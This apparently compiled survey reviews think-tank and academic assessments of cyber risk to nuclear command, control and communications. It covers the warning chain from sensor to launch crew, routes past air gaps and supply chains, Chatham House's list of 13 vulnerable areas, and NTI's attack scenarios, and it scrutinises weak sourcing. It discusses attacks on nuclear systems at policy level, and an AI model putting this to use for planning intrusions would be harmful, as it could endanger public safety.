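# Think-tank and academic assessments of cyber risk to nuclear command and control

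## What nuclear command and control is and why outsiders study it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders. Much of it now runs on computers, and since the 2010s researchers at think tanks and universities have tried to judge what a cyberattack on it could do. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018), a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organization, describes four concerns that recur in nearly all of this work. An attacker could make a state believe that missiles are on their way when none are, or stop a genuine order from reaching the forces. An intrusion could also help someone steal a weapon or launch one without authority, or it could leave leaders so unsure of their own weapons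 that deterrence suffers, whether or not anything has broken.

American planners require NC3 to ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use and never fly or explode without that order. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe this "always/never" requirement as a difficult balance. The political scientist Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, explains that a weapon ready at a moment's notice is easier to fire by mistake, while one behind many safeguards is easier for an enemy to destroy or disable. Cyberattacks can prevent an authorized launch by cutting a communications link, or cause an unauthorized or mistaken one through a forged order or a false warning.

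The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that, by some estimates, American nuclear command and control consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and that congressional budget analysts expect the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on maintaining and modernizing it between 2025 and 2034. Cortino and Murphy trace its piecemeal growth from the Arctic radar line of the 1950s through later additions, which individual military services tended to build and run for their own purposes.

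### One warning, from sensor to crew

The simplest way to see where a cyberattack might matter is to follow a single warning through the American system.

Nuclear command and control begins with early warning, the satellites, radars and processing centres that detect missile launches. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a rocket motor within minutes of lift-off. Ground radars in places including Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track the missile. The main fear at this stage is spoofing, which means feeding a system false information that appears to come from a genuine source. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer suggest, for example, that someone could tamper with infrared sensors before the military receives them. An attacker planning a real strike might instead jam or disrupt the sensors so that the warning came late or not at all.

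The readings then go to a processing centre. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its official handbook, divides the work into four steps: surveillance, in which sensors report an event; correlation, in which staff combine the reports with intelligence; warning, in which they check the result, partly by speaking to the sensor sites; and assessment, in which the commander of North American air defence judges how likely it is that an attack is under way. According to a radio report carried by Ideastream Public Media (2017), the warning team in Colorado has three minutes to tell a real missile from a false alarm.

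The chief protection against error at this point is dual phenomenology, the rule that two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellite and radar, must confirm a warning. Sunlight on clouds may fool an infrared satellite, but it should not produce a missile track on a radar. It is a little unclear how firm the rule is. *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, treats the second source as a requirement, while the Department of Defense says only that two sources "help clarify" what is happening. A second sensor also doesn't help much if the fault is in the processing system, where both streams of data meet, because a false alert that entered there might look like two sensors agreeing. Unal and Lewis think that tampering with these central points would, at the very least, make those who rely on dual phenomenology lose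 confidence in it.

If the assessment points to an attack, an emergency conference connects the president with the defense secretary and senior commanders, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. An attacker could cut or slow the lines between them, or the lines could work but carry false data from an earlier step. Participants may also want to ask the other side what is happening, but the channels for doing so can fail too. In one of the NTI scenarios, Russian commanders receive an unlikely warning of incoming missiles and cannot reach their American counterparts to check it.

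The US president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. A Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority puts the flight time of a missile from Russia at around 30 minutes, and that of a missile from a submarine close to the American coast at perhaps half as long. Some analysts estimate that, after the mechanical and administrative steps, the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. An attacker can corrupt the information the president sees, though there may be nothing to hack in the decision itself. Any delay in the earlier steps also leaves the president less time to decide.

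The time pressure comes from launch on warning, which means firing missiles after an attack is detected but before it lands (the Congressional Research Service calls this "launch under attack"). Missiles in fixed silos create most of the pressure, since bombers can take off early and submarines at sea may survive. Critics of the option argue that a president who could not launch so quickly would have to wait for better information. Its defenders reply that the president is always free to wait, and is unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack by Russia. That reply is fairly persuasive about accidental false alarms but weaker against spoofing, because a competent forger would try to make the warning look unambiguous.

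A president ordering a launch would first prove his identity with codes from a card he carries, then send the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, the Nebraska headquarters that directs the nuclear forces. From there it would travel to missile silos, bombers and submarines as an authenticated message. An attacker could in principle forge such an order, though Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer find this less credible than their other scenarios. Delaying or blocking a real order looks more feasible, but an attacker would have to disrupt several routes at once, because orders can travel by land line, satellite or aircraft. The E-6B aircraft can itself launch land-based missiles if the ground control centres are out of action.

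Finally, the crew must check that the order is authentic and carry it out. Permissive action links, which are code locks on the weapons, help prevent anyone without the right code from using a weapon. But malicious software inside a weapon or missile could still make it fail, and a broken communications link could leave commanders unaware of its condition. The locks also don't protect against a false warning, because a president who believed it would issue a valid order.

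### Ways in

Isolation and control over parts are two of the defences most often cited against these threats. An air gap, the physical separation of a computer system from outside networks, makes intrusion harder, but people still carry equipment and files across it. Unal and Lewis point to Stuxnet, the malicious software that reached Iran's isolated uranium centrifuges on a thumb drive. They make a similar point about submarines, which are out of reach of most networks when submerged but are connected to test equipment during maintenance in port.

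In a supply-chain attack, the attacker avoids the barrier by tampering with hardware or software before it is installed in the target system. Most countries buy computer chips on the world market, and private firms in the United States and Britain build and maintain much of the nuclear arsenal. A compromised chip may pass its tests and go on working normally while it leaks or corrupts data. Replacing old equipment can remove known faults, but it also brings in more digital parts, each with its own makers and suppliers.

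### Weakness, threat and consequence

Writing on this subject often fails to distinguish between weaknesses, threats and consequences, which need separate evidence. A weakness is a flaw that someone could exploit, and a threat is an actor with the means and motive to exploit it. The consequences are what happens next, including decisions made by frightened or misinformed people. Unal and Lewis recommend examining all three together and describing them in words rather than numbers, since nobody has good figures for the probability of an attack.

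A 2010 failure shows why the distinction matters. A technical malfunction cut contact with 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes, and Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer write that a cyberattack could have done the same. That may be true, but the incident is evidence only that such a loss can happen, not that an attacker could cause one on purpose.

Lindsay stresses this gap the most. An attacker would need long reconnaissance, expert knowledge of the particular system, rehearsal, and some idea of how its operators would react when things went wrong. Stuxnet took years to prepare, and its target was a fuel plant, not a working deterrent. Lindsay concludes that other nuclear powers are the most likely intruders and that non-state groups probably have little ability of this kind. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think a fake attack warning would most plausibly come from a non-state or third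 party. The same actor seldom has both the means and the motive to fake a warning. A nuclear state has the means but would rarely want to persuade its enemy that missiles are coming, while a terrorist group might want to do so but be unable to. This is somewhat reassuring, but an intrusion made for another purpose could still cause an accident.

There can also be consequences when a system has no weakness. According to Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, a false but credible claim to have planted malicious code in a rival's weapons could damage confidence as much as the code itself.

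Entanglement is the sharing of sensors, links or bases between nuclear and conventional forces, so that an attack on one may hit the other. It is one route to inadvertent escalation, a move towards nuclear use that the actor who caused it did not expect. Both affect strategic stability, a condition in which no state has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons or to race to build more. An AI-assisted threat is a cyber or deception threat that artificial intelligence makes cheaper, faster or harder to detect, or that exploits AI inside nuclear-related systems. Proposed remedies include the no-attack pledge, a promise not to conduct cyber operations against another state's NC3, and the fail-safe review, a comprehensive, independent check of a state's safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized nuclear use.

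### What outsiders can see

Governments publish little about any of this because admitting a flaw would show attackers where to look and give rivals a reason to doubt the deterrent. States that have broken into someone else's system also keep quiet, because a target that learns of an intrusion can fix the flaw that allowed it. Unal and Lewis add that defence companies fear disclosure would hurt their share price and reputation. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) find a high level of secrecy around NC3 in every nuclear-armed state and judge that these states are becoming less open about their arsenals in general.

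Outsiders therefore rely on the evidence that does become public. Official audits come closest to inside evidence. In 2008, for instance, congressional auditors found faults in how the Los Alamos weapons laboratory identified computer users and encrypted sensitive information. Budgets show which equipment a government is replacing, and accidents such as the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 show how warning systems fail. Most of what the public knows about secret operations, such as the reported American sabotage of North Korean missile tests, comes from press reports that readers can seldom check. Researchers also interview former officials or bring them together for discussions, though these officials may be unable to share much of what they know.

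Outside researchers use scenarios, games and theory to study events that have never happened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025), for example, is background reading for scenario exercises on AI in NC3. Erik Gartzke and Lindsay's article "Thermonuclear Cyberwar" (2017) uses the theory of bargaining between rivals. These methods can show that a chain of events is coherent, but not how likely it is.

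Outside researchers can get even simple facts wrong. Cortino and Murphy cite the Pentagon's handbook when they write that at least one of the four E-4B airborne command posts is in the air at all times, but the handbook describes an aircraft ready to take off within minutes. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, summing up a workshop on ten national NC3 systems, call the claims of outside researchers "necessarily modest".

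The assessments claim least about countries other than the United States. Unal and Lewis acknowledge that their account of command and control relies mainly on American material. A few narrower studies look elsewhere. Stanislav Abaimov and Paul Ingram's *Hacking UK Trident* (2017) deals with British submarines. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) came out of talks between American and Russian experts, and Lora Saalman's 2026 SIPRI paper compares the place of AI in Chinese, Indian and American nuclear postures.

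Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The cyber studies contain almost nothing on Israel, because it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. Lindsay includes it in a rough rating of all nine states. *Israel's NC3 Profile* (Cohen, 2019) describes the Israeli system in more detail, but focuses on governance, above all the strict separation of nuclear components from the military units that would deliver them.

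| Study | Date | States covered | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartzke and Lindsay | 2017 | Nuclear rivals in general | Bargaining theory |
| Abaimov and Ingram | 2017 | Britain | Open-source technical analysis |
| Unal and Lewis | January 2018 | Mainly the United States | Survey of published material |
| Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer | September 2018 | United States | Expert group and four scenarios |
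| Hayes and colleagues | May 2019 | Ten national NC3 systems | Expert workshop |
| Lindsay | June 2019 | All nine nuclear-armed states and Iran | Theory and rough risk ratings |
| Cohen | October 2019 | Israel | Profile of nuclear governance |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | September 2023 | United States and Russia | Dialogue between non-government experts |
| Saalman | February 2026 | China, India and the United States | Comparison of postures, norms and systems |

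## Chatham House's 2018 survey of weak points

In their Chatham House paper of January 2018, Unal and Lewis follow nuclear weapons from the laboratory to the launch platform and name 13 areas where an attacker might steal, block or alter digital data. They had published the same list nine months earlier in a chapter of Borrie, Caughley and Wan's *Understanding Nuclear Weapon Risks* (2017), a volume from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). In 2018 they changed only the label, from "cyber vulnerable technologies" to areas that "could be potentially vulnerable". The later wording is more accurate because, for most entries, they identify data that an attacker might want to reach rather than a known flaw.

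### The 13 areas

The list is in no order of importance. Sorted by function, it looks like this:

| Function | Areas on the list |
|---|---|
| Communications | Links between command centres; links from command stations to missiles and their launch platforms; data that missiles send back (telemetry); links between allied command centres |
| Targeting and position data | Target information loaded before launch; real-time targeting data from space, including satellite navigation; real-time targeting data from ground stations; the position of launch platforms such as submarines |
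| Sensors and intelligence | Centres that gather and interpret intelligence; real-time weather data |
| Production and transport | Digital technology in transport; digital technology in laboratories and assembly plants |
| Automation | Robotic and autonomous systems |

The list of weak points has no separate entry for missile-warning satellites and radars. This is odd given how much depends on them, although Unal and Lewis discuss them elsewhere in the paper.

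The US Navy used a radio transmitter in Maine to send launch orders to missile submarines in the Atlantic. In the mid-1990s the Pentagon found that outside hackers could have taken control of it, according to Bruce Blair, a nuclear weapons scholar at Princeton. Blair, who heard this from military officials, described it in a 2017 New York Times opinion article, reprinted in Gulf News as *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*. The Navy then changed its procedures so that crews would never accept an unexpected launch order without checking it through a second source. Such a change can evidently remove much of the danger from a computer flaw. Unal and Lewis mention a stricter form of this rule, in which the submarine must surface, but leave out the flaw that led to it.

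The 2017 chapter illustrates the risk to targeting and position data with an accident involving the American GPS satellites. In 2016, a software fault on the ground caused 15 of them to broadcast signals that were wrong by 13 microseconds, and telecommunications systems suffered thousands of errors over 12 hours. Unal and Lewis report no effect on any weapon, but submarines and missiles also use satellite navigation. The effect of a false signal would depend on the weapon. Russia's Topol-M missile carries a satellite receiver, while newer versions of the American Trident missile have some satellite features but otherwise self-contained guidance.

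The survey includes weather data among the sensors. Submarine crews need to know the water's temperature and salinity, because both affect how well they can hide, and receiving updates may connect the vessel to an outside network. A bad ocean forecast is a much smaller problem than a forged launch order, but attackers have breached this kind of system before, when they got into an American weather satellite system in 2014.

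Production and transport involve the companies that build the weapons and their parts. Hackers breached the American defence firms General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman several times in 2010, and Lockheed Martin suffered a significant attack the next year. The large contractors often vet their staff strictly, but they may pass work to smaller firms that don't. Unal and Lewis see similar weaknesses in the foreign-made parts of North Korean missiles.

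According to the 2017 chapter's discussion of automation, Russia was field-testing robots to guard its strategic forces. Such robots depend on sensors and software that someone could tamper with. Unal and Lewis also worry that people may accept a machine's output without question.

### A survey without a ranking

The paper is based on published material, such as press reports, government documents and earlier research. Unal and Lewis also drew on a meeting of specialists in nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence at Chatham House in July 2017. They did not formally interview officials, but suggest such interviews for later research.

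From this material, Unal and Lewis compiled a list of attack routes, or "attack vectors". An attacker might send in malicious software from a distance, activate code planted earlier, or use a person who already has access. They deliberately give all routes equal weight, arguing that any one could compromise an entire system. This is a weak reason for not ranking them, because many things could in principle bring down a whole system, and a government with a limited budget needs to know which to fix first. Unal and Lewis accept this when they call for a future study to grade the threat along each route.

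Unal and Lewis also don't try out on the 13 areas their own advice to weigh threat, vulnerability and consequence together in words.

It wouldn't have been hard to start comparing the weak points by threat, vulnerability and consequence. For the Maine transmitter, the threat would be a state that wanted to forge or block launch orders. The vulnerability was serious when the Pentagon found it, and the consequence could have been catastrophic, though the second-source rule now makes a forged order less likely to succeed. For weather data, the evidence of a threat is better, since someone attacked a weather satellite system, but the likely consequence is milder. Even without probabilities, this comparison suggests that launch communications deserve more attention than weather data.

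The survey is also quite limited geographically. Unal and Lewis rely mainly on American information for command and control. Their material on other countries consists of a few lines on Perimeter, the Soviet back-up command system; a remark that Russia has begun importing computer hardware after long relying on its own; and press reports that a new British aircraft carrier used a version of Windows XP. Readers therefore can't tell whether the American system is weaker than the others or just better documented.

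### Are attacks likely?

Unal and Lewis judge the likelihood that states or non-state groups will try to hack into nuclear weapons systems to be "relatively high and increasing", a claim that attracted particular attention. They cite no source for it and don't say what the likelihood is high relative to.

The survey's best evidence is the reported American sabotage of North Korean missile tests. If the reports are right, at least one state has been willing and able to attack another's nuclear-capable missiles. But this was the world's leading cyber power acting against a much weaker country, so it is weak evidence of how often other states try. The breaches at defence companies show that attackers want military secrets and sometimes get them, but stealing a document is much easier than interfering with a missile.

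The evidence on non-state groups is weaker still. Unal and Lewis are concerned that hackers and organized criminals are working together more closely, and give two examples. In 2000, people with mafia links cloned a Sicilian bank's online system in a plan to divert about $400 million, and drug smugglers worked with hackers to get into the container system at the port of Antwerp. Neither group was interested in nuclear weapons. Unal and Lewis also note that organized criminals want money while terrorists want to cause fear, which makes it unclear why criminals would help terrorists attack a nuclear arsenal.

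Unal and Lewis claim that attempts are increasing but don't compare the number of attempts at two dates. They are more open about their reasoning in the 2017 chapter, where they infer from growing attacks in other fields that nuclear weapons establishments "may face similar potential attacks". In that chapter they also say that technical defences, air gaps and staff training may be enough to prevent serious harm, though some theft of information is likely. They dropped this reservation in 2018 without citing any new attack on a nuclear force that would explain the change.

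The claim may well be right. Blair writes that hackers were "constantly bombarding" American nuclear networks around 2010. But to succeed, an attacker must get into a connected system, cross from there into the system that matters, change something important, and do so without the operators noticing and correcting it. Many attempts may fail at the first step.

Even a perfect count of attempts is not enough to estimate the risk without some idea of the success rate. Suppose that each attempt independently has a one-in-a-million chance of success (an invented figure). A thousand attempts would then give about a 0.1% chance of at least one success, while a million would give about 63%. It also matters what counts as an attempt, since the term covers both an automated probe of a laboratory's public website and a long operation against a missile.

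The distinction is easy to miss. Computer Weekly's *Nuclear weapons’ cyber attack risk relatively high, says report* includes the word "attempted" in its opening sentence but not in its headline, the part most people will remember.

Two months after the paper appeared, Unal gave a more demanding account of what a successful attack would require. In *Cyber Armageddon*, a short article for Chatham House's magazine, Unal (2018) argues that an attack on nuclear weapons systems would take "extraordinary state-level capabilities". Attackers would need physical or virtual access to closed networks, which they could get only by exploiting a range of weaknesses. These might include compromised supplies, poor design, altered hardware or software, and hidden digital connections. An insider at a weapons complex could also plant malware that might lie dormant for months or years.

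In March 2018 Unal described an attack that combined several weaknesses with the resources of a state. That is hard to reconcile with parts of the earlier work. In their 2017 chapter, Unal and Lewis described cyber technologies as within reach of most states and non-state actors, and as giving terrorist groups new opportunities for high-impact attacks. In January 2018 they wrote that a well-crafted attack needs only "a single port of entry".

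The March account is more convincing, and Lindsay came to a similar view the following year. It is also consistent with the January claim if that claim is only about attempts, since many groups may try to break in but few could do much once inside. An insider could help a weaker group somewhat by giving it access it couldn't gain alone, though the group would still need to know how to use that access. A group that never got near a weapon could still steal personnel records or the layout of a base.

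Unal sees danger in suspected intrusions as well as successful ones. In a passage quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *In the News* (2018), she argues that the mere suspicion that cyberattacks have made nuclear weapons unreliable should make governments rethink how leaders react to cyber risks in a crisis. Suspicion is easy to create, so this concern doesn't depend on attackers having extraordinary capabilities.

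### Checking three examples

The paper surveys published material, so it can be no more reliable than its sources. Three of its more striking examples are less well supported than they appear.

Unal and Lewis write early in the paper that American Minuteman missile silos "are believed to be particularly vulnerable to cyberattacks". Later they write that an Obama administration report revealed weaknesses in the silos' internet connections that could make the missiles' guidance systems malfunction. They cite the same opinion article by Blair for both statements.

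Blair's own account differs in several ways. After the 2010 loss of contact with the 50 Wyoming missiles, Obama told investigators to look for similar vulnerabilities. According to officials involved, the investigators found that hackers could have used the silos' internet connections to shut down the guidance systems and put the missiles out of action for days or weeks. Blair doesn't mention any published report, and the investigation's conclusions were still classified in 2019. He also says the weakness was "discovered and rectified".

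Accounts of the 2010 failure differ in detail, but all attribute it to faulty equipment. Blair blames a badly installed circuit card. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) described a fault in the underground cable system and saw no sign of hacking. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the electronic messages checking on each missile had fallen out of sync, like 50 people trying to talk at once on the same walkie-talkie channel.

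The Minuteman example is a report of a past weakness that could have disabled missiles rather than launched them. Its sources are unnamed officials, and Blair, who wanted to abolish silo-based missiles, had a reason to stress the danger. But he also said the flaw had been fixed, which someone trying only to alarm readers might have left out. His article doesn't support the claim that the silos were still especially vulnerable in 2018.

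The example of the Patriot missiles is weaker. Unal and Lewis write that German-owned Patriots in Turkey "were reported to have been hacked in 2015". Patriot is a conventional air-defence system, so even a confirmed hack would be evidence about nuclear weapons only by analogy. Their source, The Hacker News (2015), relayed a report by a German trade publication, Behörden Spiegel, that the missiles had carried out "unexplained" commands. The Hacker News also reported that the German defence ministry denied the story and called such a hack extremely unlikely. Unal and Lewis omit the denial, although they include the British defence ministry's reply to the reports about Windows XP.

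Abbany (2015), in *Has Germany's Patriot missile system been hacked?*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, asked the people involved about the claim. A ministry spokesman said officials had investigated intensively and found nothing. The editor of Behörden Spiegel stood by an unnamed source in the German armed forces sector, but added that the Patriot claim filled only four or five lines of a longer article on military equipment. Sandro Gaycken, an IT security expert who had advised the German government, had heard that the incident never happened, though he thought it conceivable.

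The story is too poorly supported to count as a known incident, because its only source is anonymous and no one seems to have confirmed it since. The defence ministry's denial doesn't disprove it, since the ministry might well conceal a real breach.

The story has nevertheless continued to circulate. Van Benthem and Lahmann's *Alleged hacking of Patriot missiles (2014-2015)*, part of a legal reference work hosted by NATO's cyber defence centre, calls the hack alleged and reports the denial, but cites Unal and Lewis among its sources. A reader who finds the story in several places might think that several people had confirmed it, when every version goes back to the same few lines. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, warn of the same problem in estimates of weapons numbers, where reports that keep citing one another can create an echo chamber.

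In the third example, Unal and Lewis write that Russia "has developed an autonomous submarine" able to launch ballistic missiles that can carry nuclear warheads. They cite a blog post, Griffin's *Russias tests its new autonomous nuclear submarine off the US coast* (2016), but Griffin describes a large underwater drone, known to the Pentagon as Kanyon, that would carry a nuclear warhead to a port or coastal city. He mentions no ballistic missiles on it, and he quotes an American official who thought the drone was years from deployment.

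Griffin isn't an ideal source in any case. His headline puts a test of the drone off the American coast, but he writes that officials didn't reveal the location. The Washington Free Beacon, which reported the November 2016 test, citing Pentagon sources, also had no details of where it took place or how it went. In *Did Russia test doomsday weapon in Arctic waters?*, the Barents Observer considered the White Sea or the eastern Barents Sea more likely.

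The mention of ballistic missiles may have come from the 2017 chapter, in which Unal and Lewis wrote, without citing a source, that Russia was testing robots that could launch them. The submarine built to carry the drones may also have caused the confusion. According to The Barents Observer, its hull resembles that of a Russian ballistic-missile submarine, but it carries six drones instead of missiles.

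The underlying weapons programme is real, and Russia now calls the drone Poseidon. The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* (2026) reports that a purpose-built carrier began sea trials in August 2026, but that a finished, deployable weapon is still unconfirmed. Unal and Lewis were right that Russia was working on an unmanned nuclear weapon for use at sea, but wrong about what it was and how far it had got.

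None of this undermines their general argument that digital parts create new ways into nuclear systems, but readers should trace each example to its source before citing it as evidence that such attacks have happened.

### Eighteen scenarios or 72?

Unal and Lewis recommend that governments prepare by working through possible attacks. They count "at a minimum" 18 scenarios involving an aggressor and a defender, which is the nine nuclear-armed states multiplied by the two roles.

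Each of the nine states could attack any of the other eight, which gives 9 × 8 = 72 pairs of attacker and target. The order matters because an Indian operation against Pakistan's command system would be quite different from a Pakistani operation against India's.

Even 72 is too low to cover everything. One of Unal and Lewis's examples, an improper launch in Pakistan, needn't involve another nuclear-armed state. Blair asks whether a foreign agent could launch one country's missiles against a third country. If all three countries were nuclear-armed, there would be 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 possible combinations of intruder, missile owner and target.

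The number 18 makes more sense as a count of background studies, with each country examined once as a defender and once as an attacker. For each defender, researchers would need to establish how the country detects an attack, who can order a launch, how the order reaches the forces, which forces would survive a first strike, and where the equipment comes from. For each attacker, they would ask what the country can do, what access it might have, and why it would take the risk. They could then combine the studies in pairs.

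These details differ a good deal between countries. Kristensen and colleagues report that the American president decides alone, while the Russian president needs the signature of either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff. Forging a Russian launch order would therefore be a different problem from forging an American one, and a study of the American system would be a poor guide to it.

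Some of the work would still have to be done separately for each pair of countries, because missile flight times and the chance that leaders could reach each other in a crisis vary from pair to pair. The obvious way to keep the task manageable is to leave out pairs that are unlikely to fight, such as Britain and France.

Unfortunately, outsiders know least about those pairs. Kristensen and colleagues are most confident in their estimates of American, British and French nuclear forces, less confident in those for Russia, and least confident in those for China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, where information is scarce, unreliable or both. One of these last five is the defender in 40 of the 72 pairs. Only six pairs involve two of the three most open countries, and those three are allies.

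Less is probably known about command systems than these rankings suggest. Kristensen and colleagues are mainly counting weapons, and they can use satellite photographs of silos, submarines and air bases. Photographs don't show what software a command centre runs or how its staff would respond to a suspicious message. Interviews might help, and Unal and Lewis suggest asking current and former officials in nuclear-armed and host countries how confident they were in their own digital systems. They don't expect governments to be forthcoming, even with each other, except perhaps Britain and the United States.

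## The Nuclear Threat Initiative's study of US systems

Unal and Lewis advised governments to prepare by working through possible attacks. Eight months later, in September 2018, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer did this for the United States in a study for NTI. They describe four scenarios for a cyberattack on American nuclear systems and consider whether each could happen.

The study came out of a group that NTI set up in 2016. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, Sam Nunn, a former senator, and Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, chaired it. The members included Eugene Habiger, a retired general who had led Strategic Command, and scholars such as Joseph Nye and Scott Sagan. James Acton, Andrew Futter and Herb Lin also took part, and each has written his own studies of cyber risks to nuclear weapons, so agreement between those studies and NTI's is less independent than it may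 look.

The group met twice. In September 2016 members agreed that the threat was a real concern and began to list the systems and attacks that mattered most. In June 2017 they went through the four scenarios. They later commented on a draft, but NTI didn't require them to endorse the text. Of the 33 people NTI lists, 13 had some affiliation with it, including both authors. The study is best read as NTI's view, informed by a very experienced group, rather than as a joint finding. This first phase covered only the United States. NTI took up Russia in later talks between non-government experts.

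The group had experience of government but limited public evidence to work with. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's web page about the project, *Developing Options to Address Cyber Threats to Nuclear Weapons*, little is understood about the subject because the systems are so sensitive. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer argue that nobody can assume a nuclear system with digital parts is free of tampering, given how much of the equipment is digital and how fast the threat is changing. The Initiative's press release makes a stronger claim in its title, *New Report Finds Nuclear Weapons and Related Systems Increasingly Vulnerable to Cyberattack*. The study does not support the word "increasingly", because it does not compare vulnerability at two dates.

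### Four scenarios and their precedents

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer chose the scenarios because their consequences would be severe. They call all four plausible but give no probabilities, saying only that likelihood varies between scenarios and will change over time.

They also write that nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system. That is true only if anonymous press reports don't count as disclosure, since reports of American sabotage of North Korean missile tests had already appeared. In place of such attacks, they offer eight other incidents and reported operations as precedents:

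| Precedent | Scenario | Involved nuclear weapons or their command systems? | Involved hacking or malicious software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American false alarms, 1980 | False warning | Yes | No |
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | False warning | Yes | No |
| Loss of contact with missiles in Wyoming, 2010 | Cut communications | Yes | No |
| Computer worm at an Ohio power station, 2003 | Cut communications | No | Yes |
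| Attack on a Ukrainian electricity company, 2015 | Cut communications | No | Yes |
| Reported American plan to plant cyber weapons in Russian infrastructure | Tampered components | No | Yes |
| Reported Russian access to American and European infrastructure | Tampered components | No | Yes |
| Coup attempt in Turkey, 2016 | Theft | Yes | No |

No precedent has a "yes" in both columns. Most of the nuclear precedents are accidents, which can show that a system may fail and how people react when it does. The non-nuclear precedents are evidence that attackers can get into other computers. The scenarios combine nuclear failures with computer intrusions, but whether an attacker could cause those failures on purpose remains a matter of judgment.

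### A false warning

In the first scenario, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) show incoming missiles in the middle of the night, during a period of high tension with Russia. The president knows the warning may be false but has only minutes to choose between firing back and risking the loss of much of the American arsenal. The false data could come from sensors tampered with before delivery or from a forged alert in the warning computers. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer say this could "absolutely" happen, their firmest verdict on any of the four scenarios.

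The study treats the likely attacker as a non-state group or some other third party. This is hard to reconcile with its main technical source, the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). The board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, sorted attackers into six tiers. Those in the top two can spend years and billions of dollars creating weaknesses in well-protected systems, and the board thought only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, could do this. Tampering with a missile-warning sensor before delivery seems to need that level of skill. Forging an alert inside the computers might need less, but the attacker would still have to get into them.

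The best-documented precedent is the series of American false alarms in June 1980, which Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explains that NORAD constantly sent messages to three other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip in the communications equipment replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random.

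At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, the Nebraska headquarters of the bomber force, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. NORAD staff said they had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's command centre received its own warning of submarine-launched missiles. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. Three days later NORAD staff deliberately reproduced the fault, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

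Staff at all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and some radars sent their readings directly to all four posts as well as through NORAD's computers, and these direct feeds showed no attack. The supposed attack didn't unfold as a real one would, and the numbers differed from post to post.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer overstate how close the incident came to nuclear war when they write that the truth emerged "in the minutes remaining" before the president would have had to order a strike. Officials assessed warnings in up to three stages of conference call, and only the last would have included the president. Hart and Goldwater report that nobody had ever convened that call and conclude that the country was "in no way" close to nuclear war.

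Others were more worried. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told President Carter that he considered the situation "very serious", according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Congressional auditors from the GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgments are compatible with the calmer ones, because bombers can take off too early without anyone being about to launch a missile.

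The 1980 alarms are strong evidence that one cheap part could put false attack data on screens in several command centres, but weaker evidence that an attacker could make people believe the data. The random 2s were easy to recognize as an error, whereas a competent forger would send consistent data to every centre. But the forger would also have to deal with the direct sensor feeds, which the broken chip didn't affect.

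An incident in November 1979 matches the scenario more closely, although Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer don't use it. Simulated data showing a mass attack got into NORAD's live computer system by mistake. Eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, according to the National Security Archive. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the Archive collection that Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer cite for the 1980 incident, describes a call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. He was about to ring the president when the warning turned out to be false. The realistic data got much further than the random digits did in June 1980.

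Hart and Goldwater also saw the opposite danger, and asked whether the command posts could have coped with a real attack if someone had first introduced "stray and erroneous data" into the system. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer similarly suggest in a footnote that a state would be more likely to disrupt early warning to hide an attack than to fake one.

Before the changes that followed June 1980, NORAD staff could not see what their own system was sending to the other posts. They then gained a display that showed them, and the line-checking message no longer looked like an attack report. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. The GAO put the cost of fixing the 46-cent chip, the test procedures and the related problems at more than $16 million. Its 1981 report, *NORAD's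 Missile Warning System*, also criticized poor management and computers unsuited to the job.

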